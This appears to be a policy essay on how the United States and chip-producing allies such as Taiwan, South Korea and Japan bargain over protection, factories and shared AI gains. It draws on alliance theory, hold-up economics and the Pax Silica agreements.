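Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two fears that allies have to balance. A state may fear *abandonment*, in which an ally leaves or fails to help when it matters, and *entrapment*, in which an ally drags it into a war over interests the state does not share. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. If the United States promised to defend Taiwan in all circumstances, Taiwan would worry less about abandonment, but an American president would have less control over whether the country went to war.

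Donald Trump voiced the fear of entrapment in a May 2026 television interview. He said Taiwan's leaders were moving towards independence because they wanted a war and thought they had US backing, according to *Trump thinks Taiwan is a ‘very good negotiating chip’ with China* (Mistreanu, 2026).

Host countries can also be pulled into their ally's conflicts. American forces would probably use their bases in Japan in a war over Taiwan, which would make Japan a target. South Korea has already suffered less severe harm, as CNAS notes, when China retaliated against its economy for accepting an American missile-defence system in 2016.

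James Morrow's *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) explains why a strong state might accept such risks. The weak ally gains security and in return offers bases or adjusts its policies, which gives the strong state *autonomy*, Morrow's term for the freedom to pursue the changes it wants in the world. Morrow expects these unequal alliances to form more easily and last longer than alliances between equals, because each side gives up something it values less than what it gets.

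Export controls on chipmaking machines fit Morrow's account. Pham and Scholten note in *The Chain of Peace* (2026) that the United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales to China alongside its own controls. Dutch and Japanese companies gave up customers, and the United States gained a tool against China. An ally whose factories the leader needs could also offer production, and might then keep more control over its foreign policy. But Morrow also expects alliances to come under strain when either side's power changes, and AI could change the leader's power very quickly.

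### The silicon shield

Taiwan has no defense treaty, so it has looked to its chip industry for protection. This idea is called the *silicon shield*, a term Asia Times attributes to a 2000 article by the journalist Craig Addison. The argument has four premises: the United States needs Taiwan's chips, it could not replace them in time, it would fight to keep them, and China believes it would.

The need for Taiwan's chips is the easiest part of the argument to defend. Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors and assembles the machines that hold them. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first custom chip.

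The United States is trying to reduce this dependence. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029, but Taiwan's government has called a shift of that size impossible, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Slow progress in Arizona suggests that Taiwan is right about the date. David Feith, a former US National Security Council official, told a Taipei forum in June that Taiwan's role was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). Still, the shield would be temporary, and Taiwan's importance shortens it by giving other countries a reason to build substitutes.

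It is much less certain that the United States would fight for the chips. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's plants could not justify a war with nuclear-armed China. Fighting might not preserve the US chip supply anyway, because the plants depend on constant deliveries of foreign chemicals, parts and fuel, and would probably stop production soon after a war or blockade began.

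The United States might defend Taiwan for reasons other than its chips. A Taipei Times (2025) column calls the silicon shield a myth because the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, long before the island made advanced chips. If so, Taiwan could lose its lead in chips and still have American protection. But American support was less constant than the column suggests. In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would not defend the island, and he changed course only when the Korean War began that June. American interest in Taiwan has depended on wider rivalries, and the current one with China includes AI.

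### Would the shield deter China?

Pham and Scholten think the silicon shield works because TSMC depends on foreign suppliers, and that most accounts misunderstand this. Seizing TSMC's plants would be pointless for China because they need Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals. If TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a reason to invade, because it could seize the plants and run them. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Pham and Scholten call the network of suppliers a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

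The argument that China could not profit from captured factories is persuasive. That removes one motive for an invasion, but probably not the main one. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that China's wish to rule Taiwan is much older than the AI boom and does not depend on economic benefit. Chinese regulators are even considering banning the country's own chip designers from using foreign foundries, including TSMC.

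Such a ban would weaken the shield. A war that stopped Taiwanese production would hurt both the American and Chinese AI industries today, but would mostly hurt the American one once China had learned to manage without TSMC. A Chinese government that feared losing the AI race for good might then see the destruction of the plants as a gain.

A simple model combines these considerations. Let *p* be the chance China sees of the United States fighting, *G* what China would gain from an attack if the United States stayed out, and *L* what China would lose if the United States fought. An attack looks worthwhile to China when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so deterrence requires *p* to be at least *G* / (*G* + *L*).

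If *G* is 40 and *L* is 60, a 40% chance of American intervention is enough to deter an invasion. If crippling American AI raises *G* to 80, the necessary chance rises to 57%. If *G* stays at 40 and better weapons on the island raise *L* to 90, the necessary chance falls to 31%. Arms can therefore make up for doubts about American willingness to fight. The model leaves out blockades and other pressure short of invasion, which China could keep below the level that would lead the United States to intervene.

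### Do plants in Arizona weaken it?

In September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked Taiwan to agree to an equal split of chip production between the two countries. Lutnick said Taiwan had about 95% of that production and argued that the United States could not defend the island if it relied on Taiwan for the chips in its own weapons, KEYT reported. He suggested "some kind of security guarantee" in return, according to *Taiwan pressured to move 50% of chip production to US*. Lawrence Chung of the South China Morning Post interpreted the remark as a warning that the United States could not guarantee Taiwan's defence unless production moved.

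Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that its negotiators had never agreed to such a split and would not. The January 2026 trade agreement gave Taiwan lower tariffs in return for investment, but its published terms contain no security guarantee.

Lutnick's argument has some merit. An American army supplied by chip plants at home could fight for longer, which raises *L*. Lutnick also said that the United States would still be unable to live without the half of its chips made in Taiwan. But the plants would also make it easier for the United States to stay out of a war, which lowers *p*. Pham and Scholten warn that a United States insulated from a conflict would be less willing to defend Taiwan. The plants' effect on deterrence depends on whether *p* or *L* changes more. In the example above, a fall in *p* from 50% to 35% would end deterrence if *L* stayed at 60, but not if *L* rose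 to 90.

Goldstein has the opposite worry, that TSMC's Arizona investment might come to look like a large bribe that gives Americans a new economic interest in protecting Taiwan. Both effects are possible, at different times. As long as the Arizona plants depend on engineers, parts and new processes from Taiwan, the investment ties the two countries together, because a war there would damage the plants too. If the plants could run and improve without Taiwan, they would be a substitute for it.

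Taiwan's government seems to recognise this. After TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans in July 2026, the cabinet said it would work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Pham and Scholten would accept a TSMC plant in Arizona as a hedge, but not an attempt to copy the whole supply chain in the United States.

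### What Taiwan's officials and public say

Taiwanese officials mostly present the chips as a reason for the United States to help, and avoid threatening to withhold them. In November 2026 Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that American AI ambitions depended on Taiwan, which he called an "indispensable" partner. In reply, the State Department praised Taiwan's economy and democracy and welcomed TSMC's investment, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026).

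Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu linked chips to weapons more directly. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, Wu said that arming Taiwan and letting its chip industry keep serving the world were both important American interests. Although Taiwan's factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, Wu took a modest position when asked whether the next arms package might be delayed further. He said that guarantees would be best, but that for now Taiwan could only prepare, communicate and make requests, according to AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

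Others in Taiwan's debate also see the chips as a danger. *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, by Roger Chifeng Liu (2026) of National Sun Yat-sen University, treats the concentration of chipmaking as a source of both influence and vulnerability. Iannone (2026), in the Taipei Times commentary *Taiwan’s ‘AI shield’ needs ASEAN*, suggests that a central place in the AI economy might leave the island more exposed. *The ‘Silicon Shield’ Is a Danger to Taiwan and America*, published in The National Interest, goes further and argues that the shield tempts Taiwan to neglect its own defences. It calls for the United States to reduce Taiwan's dominance in chips while supplying it with arms.

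Taiwan has promised to raise defence spending to 5% of its GDP, which suggests that its government does not rely on chips alone for security. ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026) reports that, for five years, polls by the government-funded Institute for National Defense and Security Research have found that about half of Taiwanese people expect the United States to send troops if China invades. That share hardly changed while demand for Taiwan's AI chips soared. Either people do not judge American intentions mainly by chips, or American pressure on TSMC cancelled out any reassurance the chips gave. According to the Stimson Center article, this pressure has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States.

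### What Seoul and Tokyo obtained

South Korea has come closest to an open exchange of industry for defence. Its 2025 agreement with the United States combined the shipbuilding pledge with American approval for nuclear-powered submarines, which can stay underwater far longer than its current ones. In the White House fact sheet, the United States also reaffirmed its commitment to defend South Korea, including with nuclear weapons. South Korea in turn planned to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030 and to raise its defence spending to 3.5% of GDP.

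*Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a plan to start its nuclear submarine project in 2027 and deploy the first submarine in the late 2030s. But South Korea has no agreement on reactor fuel, which it wants from the United States. It is seeking a separate military nuclear arrangement like the one that allowed the United States and Britain to help Australia, and the two governments have held one vice-ministerial meeting involving the foreign ministry. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, may examine any deal more closely because many of them worry about the spread of nuclear technology.

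Eliot Kang, a former US nonproliferation official, warned in June that talk of South Korean nuclear weapons could complicate the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). The submarines would give South Korea some military independence, but it would depend on the United States for their fuel. It won approval for them mainly with shipyards and money, not with memory chips.

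Japan obtained fewer new commitments. At a February 2025 summit where its prime minister promised to raise Japanese investment in the United States to $1 trillion, Trump reaffirmed that the defence treaty covers the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. When tariff talks began that April, Trump also wanted to discuss the cost of American military support, but Japan tried to keep the two subjects separate. In the July trade deal, Japan promised to buy billions of dollars more of American defence equipment each year. Japan's caution makes sense because it already has a treaty, and linking defence to trade would invite the United States to demand something in return for a promise it has already made.

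The Philippines, which also has a defence treaty, hopes for a similar exchange. It joined the Pax Silica supply-chain initiative in April 2026 and is to host a 16-square-kilometre industrial zone for chips and AI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* argues that this would give the United States and its allies more reason to protect Philippine shipping routes from China. That is plausible, but the factories have not been built yet.

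### Protection during a fast takeoff

In a fast AI takeoff, AI abilities and then industrial output would rise steeply within a few years, and the United States might become much better at protecting its allies. It now struggles to supply even the weapons it has already sold. Taiwan is waiting for almost $30 billion worth, according to ABC News. The defence scholar Kuo Yu-jen blames production limits more than politics, since American forces are using some of the same rockets in the Iran war. AI-run factories could clear such a backlog and produce far more drones and missile interceptors.

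In the early years many of those factories would be in host countries. Japan and South Korea could help make the weapons that protect the factories, which gives the United States a reason to share designs and production licences. Later, when the United States could quickly replace what the hosts make, protecting them would be cheaper but less necessary.

Host countries would need protection that arrives quickly. If the American economy began doubling every year in 2030, it would be 256 times as large by 2038, around when South Korea hopes to deploy its first nuclear-powered submarine. The submarine might be obsolete by then. Interceptors, stockpiled parts and a licence to make weapons locally would be worth more.

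The years of the American AI buildout could be the most dangerous for a host country. If China expected AI to give the United States a lasting military advantage, it might prefer to act before that happened, and the factories supplying the buildout would be obvious targets. China could slow the buildout with sabotage or missile strikes on a memory plant in South Korea or a chip plant in Taiwan, without having to capture either. A host that increases production for the United States therefore takes on a military risk, and could reasonably ask for air defences around its plants in return.

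AI-run weapons would create a new dependence. If a host's air defences used an American model, the United States could weaken them by withholding updates, much as its export controls cut off Fable 5 within hours. A host could protect itself by insisting on copies of the model that run on its own computers.

### A payment or a threat?

Whether protection is a payment or a threat depends on what happens if the two sides do not agree. Take the earlier example, in which an agreement gives the leader 75 units and the host 25. Suppose protection costs the leader 3 units a year and is worth 12 to the host. A host without protection could buy it for 7.5 units, which would split the net gain of 9 equally and leave each side 4.5 better off.

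Suppose the host already has protection and the leader threatens to withdraw it until they agree. Without a deal, the leader would have 63 units instead of 60, and the host would have −2 instead of 10. The deal then gives the leader 82.5 units and the host 17.5. The host again gives up 7.5 units, but this time only to keep the protection it already had.

The threat is weaker if withdrawal would also endanger the leader's supplies. In this example, it stops working once the leader would lose 12 units, as much as the host. A chip industry may contribute most to its host's security by making abandonment too damaging for the United States to threaten, even if it doesn't give the United States enough reason to fight a war. Taiwan would still have more to lose, because its survival as a self-governing country is at stake.

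A rival can also bid against the host by offering the leader something to withhold protection. In May 2026 Trump said that approval of a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan depended on China, and called it "a very good negotiating chip". He had been asking China to buy more American goods and to put pressure on Iran, according to Mistreanu. In the example, selling protection leaves the leader 4.5 units better off. If China offered 4 units to withhold it, nothing would change. An offer of 6 would force the host to raise its payment from 7.5 to 9, and an offer of 10 would be more than the host could match.

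Trump had not approved the package by mid-November, but an earlier $11 billion package was going ahead, and Taiwan received five long-delayed fighter jets in October and November. These deliveries matter more than a promise, because nobody can bargain with weapons that are already on the island. They may also matter more in a war. ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion* warns that Chinese missiles and aircraft could delay American reinforcements, and recommends mines, small submarines and land-based defences that Taiwan could use until help arrived.

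## Why promises to share later gains are hard to trust

The fighter jets that reached Taiwan in October and November can no longer be withheld, but most of what a leader could offer in return for a host's factories would come later. A share of future profits, early access to future models and protection in a future war all depend on how the leader behaves after the host has done its part. The leader could break such promises because the host cannot take back its investment, or because the leader has grown too strong to need the host.

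### Plants with only one buyer

*Hold-up* means reopening the terms of a deal after the other side has made an investment it cannot take back. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), by Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, gives the example of a printing press leased to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The owner breaks even, spending $1,500 a day to run the press and $4,000 a day to pay for it. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500, so once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment to just over that amount and the owner will accept, although nobody would have bought the press on those terms.

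The owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper that has to print tonight cannot find another press in time, so the owner can raise the price.

Suppose a Korean company builds a plant to stack memory for one American chip designer. If no other customer wants that type of memory, the American company can demand a lower price once the plant is finished. If the American company has designed its chip around that memory and has data centres waiting for it, the Korean company can demand a higher one. Today's shortage favours the Korean company, but memory makers have been through many gluts, and another would favour the American company.

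The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". Many companies may compete for a contract, but once the winner has built a specialised plant, it and its customer are largely stuck with each other. Fear of hold-up can do harm even if nobody attempts it, because the Korean company might respond by building a more expensive plant that can also make ordinary memory, or by building nothing.

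It is less clear how often hold-up happens. Klein and colleagues' best-known real example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors under a ten-year contract from 1919. They argued that Fisher exploited the contract when demand soared, until General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. Ronald Coase and other economists later examined the records and disputed this. General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, so Fisher had little to gain by exploiting its majority owner.

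Governments can use hold-up too. The United States came close when it threatened to raise the tariff rate it had agreed with South Korea, although South Korea was to invest in yearly instalments and had not yet put much money at risk.

### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon described a related pattern, the *obsolescing bargain*, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A government that wants a foreign company to open a mine has to offer generous terms, because the company could go elsewhere. Once the mine is open, the company cannot move it, and local people learn to run it. The government can then raise taxes or take the mine over. Chile's government raised taxes on American-owned copper mines over several decades and nationalised them in 1971.

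In Vernon's account, the country hosting an investment gains power over the foreign investor. The roles differ in a bargain over AI and factories, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan mostly own their factories already, and their foreign customer gains power by learning to do without them. A host can therefore lose its bargaining position even if nobody takes its property.

When the manufacturing allies invest in the United States, they take the investor's role in Vernon's original argument, and the US government takes the host's. TSMC's Arizona plants and the projects that Japan finances are under American jurisdiction, so the US government could change the terms later. An American company that builds a data centre in Japan takes the same risk with the Japanese government.

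Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study of manufacturing in developing countries found little sign of the obsolescing bargain in industries whose technology kept changing, because the foreign company always had something new to offer. TSMC similarly renews its bargaining position each time it develops a better process. A supplier of robot gears has less protection because its products change little from year to year.

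### When power is about to shift

A *commitment problem* arises when two sides fail to make or keep an agreement because one of them will later have the power and motive to break it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses the idea to explain wars. A declining state may attack a rising one even though both would be better off with a peaceful settlement. The declining state fears the terms the rising state will demand once it is stronger, and the rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand them.

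Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that bargaining breaks down if power shifts so far and so fast that the rising side cannot offer enough today to make up for what the other will lose. The bargain itself can cause such a shift if it is over a source of power, such as strategic territory. Factories that can build more factories would be another example. Fearon and Powell wrote about war, but a host could respond to the same fear by refusing to help.

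### Five years of supply for a later share

In the earlier example, the leader and the host produce 100 units a year together, and the host gets 25, compared with the 10 it would get alone. Suppose the leader would need ten years to replace the host's factories under this ordinary trade. The leader now asks for extra help, such as machine tools and experienced engineers, that would let it replace the factories in five years. In return, it promises the host 20 units a year from year six on.

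The host would lose 15 units a year from year six to year ten. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, that loss is equivalent to about 53 units today. The promise is worth about 310 units if the leader keeps it permanently, so the host should accept if it thinks the chance of that is above 17%.

The leader has no material reason to pay, because from year six its robots do everything the host's factories did. It saves 20 units a year by breaking the promise and loses nothing it needs.

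Before year six, the leader has more reason to keep its promise. Suppose it could cheat the host once, after which the host would never trade with it again. Let *V* be what continued cooperation is worth to the leader each year, and *d* the leader's yearly discount factor. Discounted to today, the leader would lose *dV* next year, *d²V* the year after, and so on, for a total of *dV*/(1 − *d*). It keeps its promise only if the one-off gain from cheating is no larger than this total.

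In the example *V* is 15, because the leader gets 75 units with the host and 60 without it. The leader could gain 25 by taking a year's supplies and refusing to pay for them.

| Situation | *d* | *d*/(1 − *d*) | Largest gain from cheating the leader would forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with no end in sight | 0.95 | 19 | 285 |
| 20% chance each year that robots replace the host | 0.76 | 3.2 | 47.5 |
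| No end in sight, but the leader's economy doubles every year | 0.50 | 1 | 15 |
| Robots have replaced the host | 0.95 | 19 | 0 |

The leader would pay for its supplies in the first two cases but not in the third, where *V* is zero and so patience makes no difference.

If both sides know exactly when the robots will arrive, trust can collapse much earlier. In year five the leader has no later trade to lose, so it would cheat. The host expects this and refuses to supply on credit that year, so the leader has nothing to lose by cheating in year four either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to year one. In experiments by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986), however, people playing a similar game usually cooperated until near the end, though they began cheating earlier as they gained experience. Uncertainty about the date helps, as the second row of the table shows.

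A rich leader might pay because it could easily afford to. If its output were 100 units in year six and doubled every year, the promised 20 units would be less than 1% of its output by year eleven. Gratitude, or a wish to look reliable to other countries, might then be enough to make it pay. But the United States, already very rich, gave only about 0.2% of its national income in foreign aid in 2023. A fixed 20 units would also leave the host far behind, and a promised *share* of output would become more expensive as the leader grew.

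The value of cooperation may not fall to zero, however. The host might still be a good customer, provide military bases or own mines that the leader needs. A host that expects robots to replace its factories has good reason to protect those other sources of value.

### Making a promise harder to break

**Payment in advance** requires the least trust. In the example, the host would need about 12 extra units a year for five years to make up for losing its position early. That would raise the leader's yearly payment to 37, which it could accept because any payment up to 40 leaves it no worse off than having no deal. But the host could take the money and deliver too little, so the leader would want to pay in instalments as the machines and engineers arrived.

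Powell identified a limit on payment in advance, which is that the leader may not have enough now to pay for a deal that would benefit both sides. If ordinary trade would have lasted twenty years, the host would need about 53 units a year, more than the leader could pay out of its current gains. The leader could borrow against its future output to cover the difference, which the United States can do more easily than most countries.

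The United States could even pay the host in government bonds. American banks and pension funds hold the same bonds, so a default would hurt American voters as well. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes a similar effect in England. After Parliament gained control over the Crown's finances in 1688, the government's debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years because lenders expected to get their money back. But a bond pays a fixed sum, so the host would not share in the gains from an industrial explosion.

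An **equity stake** of, say, 2% in the companies running the robots would let a host gain as they grew, without anyone having to decide each year whether to pay it. The US government could still tax foreign shareholders more heavily or freeze their shares, as it and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022. Doing this to an ally would frighten many other investors. Shares are probably the best protection for a host's income, but they don't guarantee access to models. Samsung and SK Hynix owned shares in Anthropic when the June export controls cut off access to its newest models.

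Another remedy is to give a **hostage**, Williamson's term in *Credible Commitments* (1983) for anything a party would lose by breaking its promise. In his example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the ugly one as a hostage, because the other king will be less tempted to keep her. A good hostage is therefore valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder.

A data centre on host soil is a better hostage if the host can cut its power but cannot run its chips. If the host could use the chips itself, it might seize them, and the American company would be reluctant to build there. The main weakness is that the data centre could become too small relative to the leader's economy to matter. If it was worth 1% of the leader's yearly output and that output doubled every year, it would be worth less than 0.01% of yearly output after seven years, even if its chips never aged.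 The leader would have to keep adding capacity to maintain the hostage's relative value.

Each side can give the other a hostage. Williamson's example was rival oil companies that supplied each other's customers in different regions, so neither could cut off the other without losing its own supplies. So far the hosts have given more than they have received. Taiwanese companies are building plants in Arizona and Japan is financing American power stations, but no host has completed a compute-for-access deal.

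**Treaties and domestic law** make a promise slower to break. A president can withdraw from an executive agreement quickly, but repealing an act of Congress takes a vote in both houses. Courts can also constrain a president. The Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs, though the administration soon found another legal basis for similar ones. Under American law, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. A law might protect a host for several years, which is useful if the payment is due within that time.

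**Companies that lobby to keep their contracts** have a mixed record. In December 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, which Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* interprets as a concession to the company's chief executive. Nvidia did less well in November 2026, when new controls on cloud providers led it to stop server shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, even though $104 billion of its 2025 revenue passed through its Singapore subsidiary, according to seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026). Lobbying also lasts only as long as the leader needs its allies' goods, since an American robot maker will defend its Japanese suppliers only until it can replace them.

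**AI-assisted verification** could detect secret cheating. An AI system might compare the models that American and Japanese agencies use and report only whether they match, so neither government would have to reveal its secrets. It could also check an AI company's accounts for hidden royalties, or confirm for the United States that chips in Korea were not serving Chinese customers. But the host would have to trust the AI system, which an American company would probably have built. Verification also would not help in the worked example, because the leader openly stops paying.

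### Pax Silica's promise of access

Pax Silica, the broadest agreement between the United States and its industrial partners, includes hardly any of these remedies. This American-led initiative aims to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in Washington in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign, and Taiwan came as a guest.

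In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The areas for cooperation include frontier models, computing power, chips, manufacturing and energy. But the declaration sets no date, quantity or penalty, and it does not define a trusted partner. A government that tried to provide access and failed would still have kept this promise. Every signatory makes the same promise, so Japan and South Korea have also made it to the United States.

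The promise was still a change in US policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as a complete reversal of the old approach, with no licensing requirements attached to the promise so far. This is encouraging for a host, but a policy that changed so quickly could change back.

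This partly happened in June 2026, when the export controls on Anthropic's models applied to Japan and South Korea although both had signed. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who launched Pax Silica, defended the brief restrictions as a way to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). The controls were hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise, but its wording gave neither ally grounds to complain.

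### The case for a loose coalition

The US government presents Pax Silica as a partnership from which every member gains. According to its fact sheet, quoted by Asia Times, the aims are to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use that dependence for coercion and to protect the materials and skills behind AI. Helberg compared the group to the G7 of the industrial age and said members would align their export controls and their screening of foreign investment. He also told the Financial Times that a chip's designers, the equipment used to make it and the port it leaves from may each be in a different country, according to Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration*.

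This is a reasonable argument for cooperation now, when no member can build AI hardware alone. A loose agreement is also quick to join, while a binding treaty could have taken years. Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August, and Paraguay became the 26th in October, according to Prokerala's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026). The European Union signed in June, after initial opposition from France. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gave two reasons for signing, better coordination among allies and new opportunities for European business.

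Japan and South Korea had reasons to sign that did not depend on American promises. Asia Times described the declaration as a way to keep the Trump administration happy and a signal to go ahead with their own chip projects. South Korea was planning ten new chip plants, and about 20 more companies were considering investments in Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker that hopes to catch up with TSMC. At the summit, South Korea's vice foreign minister, Kim Jina, offered to use Korean companies' strengths in batteries, chips and energy to stabilise supply chains, according to The Korea Times' *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race*, but her offer was no more binding than what the United States offered.

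The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, sees Pax Silica as a political message that introduced no new chip policies. It argues that the United States is dividing countries into allies, which help make the technology, and clients, which only buy it. In a shortage, allies would get it first. That would favour Japan and South Korea, but the United States would decide who counted as an ally.

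The United States has also kept more freedom for itself than it has given its partners. Korean companies, like the Dutch and Japanese machine makers, gave up business in China under American pressure, restricting memory sales and plant upgrades there. Yet the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in the same month it launched Pax Silica. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but acknowledges complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

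The United States has also offered little money. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of this, if any, the government had spent. Japan's investment pledge to the United States is 2,200 times the $250 million, though the comparison is rough because Japan expects to get its money back and the fund would give aid.

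### The draft letter

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department was preparing to make countries choose between Pax Silica and rival initiatives. A draft letter was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser declaration from June. Countries that also joined the rival camp would lose their place in the American-led coalition, according to the Reuters story (*US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

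Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, quotes the draft letter: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter does not name China, but its immediate cause was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in chips, had joined Pax Silica in June and then joined the Chinese organisation, making it the only country known to have joined both.

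The US government has a fair argument for exclusivity. If members share sensitive technology and coordinate export controls, a country that also works closely with China could pass on secrets or weaken the controls. A mineral supplier with ties to both sides could also cut off deliveries in a crisis.

But the letter would ask for a firm commitment in return for a vague one. The draft describes signing the declaration as a commitment, "not merely a membership subscription", although the declaration is not binding. Brookings worries most about the draft's warning against "duplicative" initiatives, which is broad enough to cover American allies' joint projects even when they have nothing to do with China.

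Adding conditions after countries have joined mildly resembles hold-up, because signing required little of them and they could leave if they disliked the new terms. The risk would be greater for a country that had already given up Chinese customers or built plants for the American market. The United States would be asking that country for what Williamson calls a hostage, something it would lose if the deal failed, without offering one in return.

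### The November declaration and the new chip controls

The State Department declined to comment on the draft, and by early December it had not publicly confirmed sending the letter. It also appears not to have expelled Kazakhstan. The department's count of signatories rose from 25 to 26 when Paraguay joined, and Free Press Journal still listed Kazakhstan as a member in November.

The US government instead turned to a smaller group, and on 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They agreed on common definitions of the technologies and infrastructure that need protection, and proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. The State Department said the agreement provides "a common baseline and a path to act on it" (quoted in Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco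 Declaration*, 2026).

The agreement has no more legal force than the first declaration. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no treaty obligations and leaves specific measures to later decisions. The text also gives more detail about protecting technology than about sharing it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from China's state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, predictably called the group an exclusive small circle that politicises the AI supply chain.

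Hosts may also struggle to keep their promises. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against the industrial zone their government agreed to build under Pax Silica. By government estimates, the zone could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, and activists say it would displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. A later Philippine government could cancel the project, so an American company that built there early would take the risk Vernon described.

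On 16 November, within a day of the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department issued the cloud controls that led Nvidia to halt shipments to Singapore, one of the signatories. The rule is aimed at Chinese companies that rent AI chips abroad, and Nvidia chose to stop shipments while it worked out how to comply. Protecting technology from China is also one of the declaration's purposes, so the United States has not broken its promise. But Singapore has lost deliveries of the hardware that Pax Silica's members promised to try to share. Cloud providers have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. How easily those in Singapore get them will be an early sign of how much membership is worth.

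## Delaying, cutting supply or changing sides

If an American promise disappoints them, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could delay or stop deliveries of goods that the AI buildout needs, or they could move closer to China. Each of these moves would hurt the country making it as well as the United States, and some would hurt that country first.

### When trade gives one side power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a threat to stop trading gives power to the side that could more easily do without the trade. The book's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with the small countries of south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany bought 59% of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of German trade. Bulgaria could not risk offending Germany, because ending the trade would have badly hurt Bulgaria and barely affected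 Germany.

Taiwan and South Korea look exposed in the same way, judging by their export figures. The United States bought 34% of Taiwan's exports in October 2026, and integrated circuits made up 32% of Taiwan's total exports (何, 2026, *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*). With servers and other electronics included, the share was 83% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge*). In South Korea, chips reached 52% of exports in November (박, 2026, *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*).

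South Korea sold more to China in November ($30.6 billion) than to the United States ($26.2 billion), according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). But these figures understate its reliance on American demand, because many of its memory chips go to Taiwan, where packagers attach them to American-designed processors.

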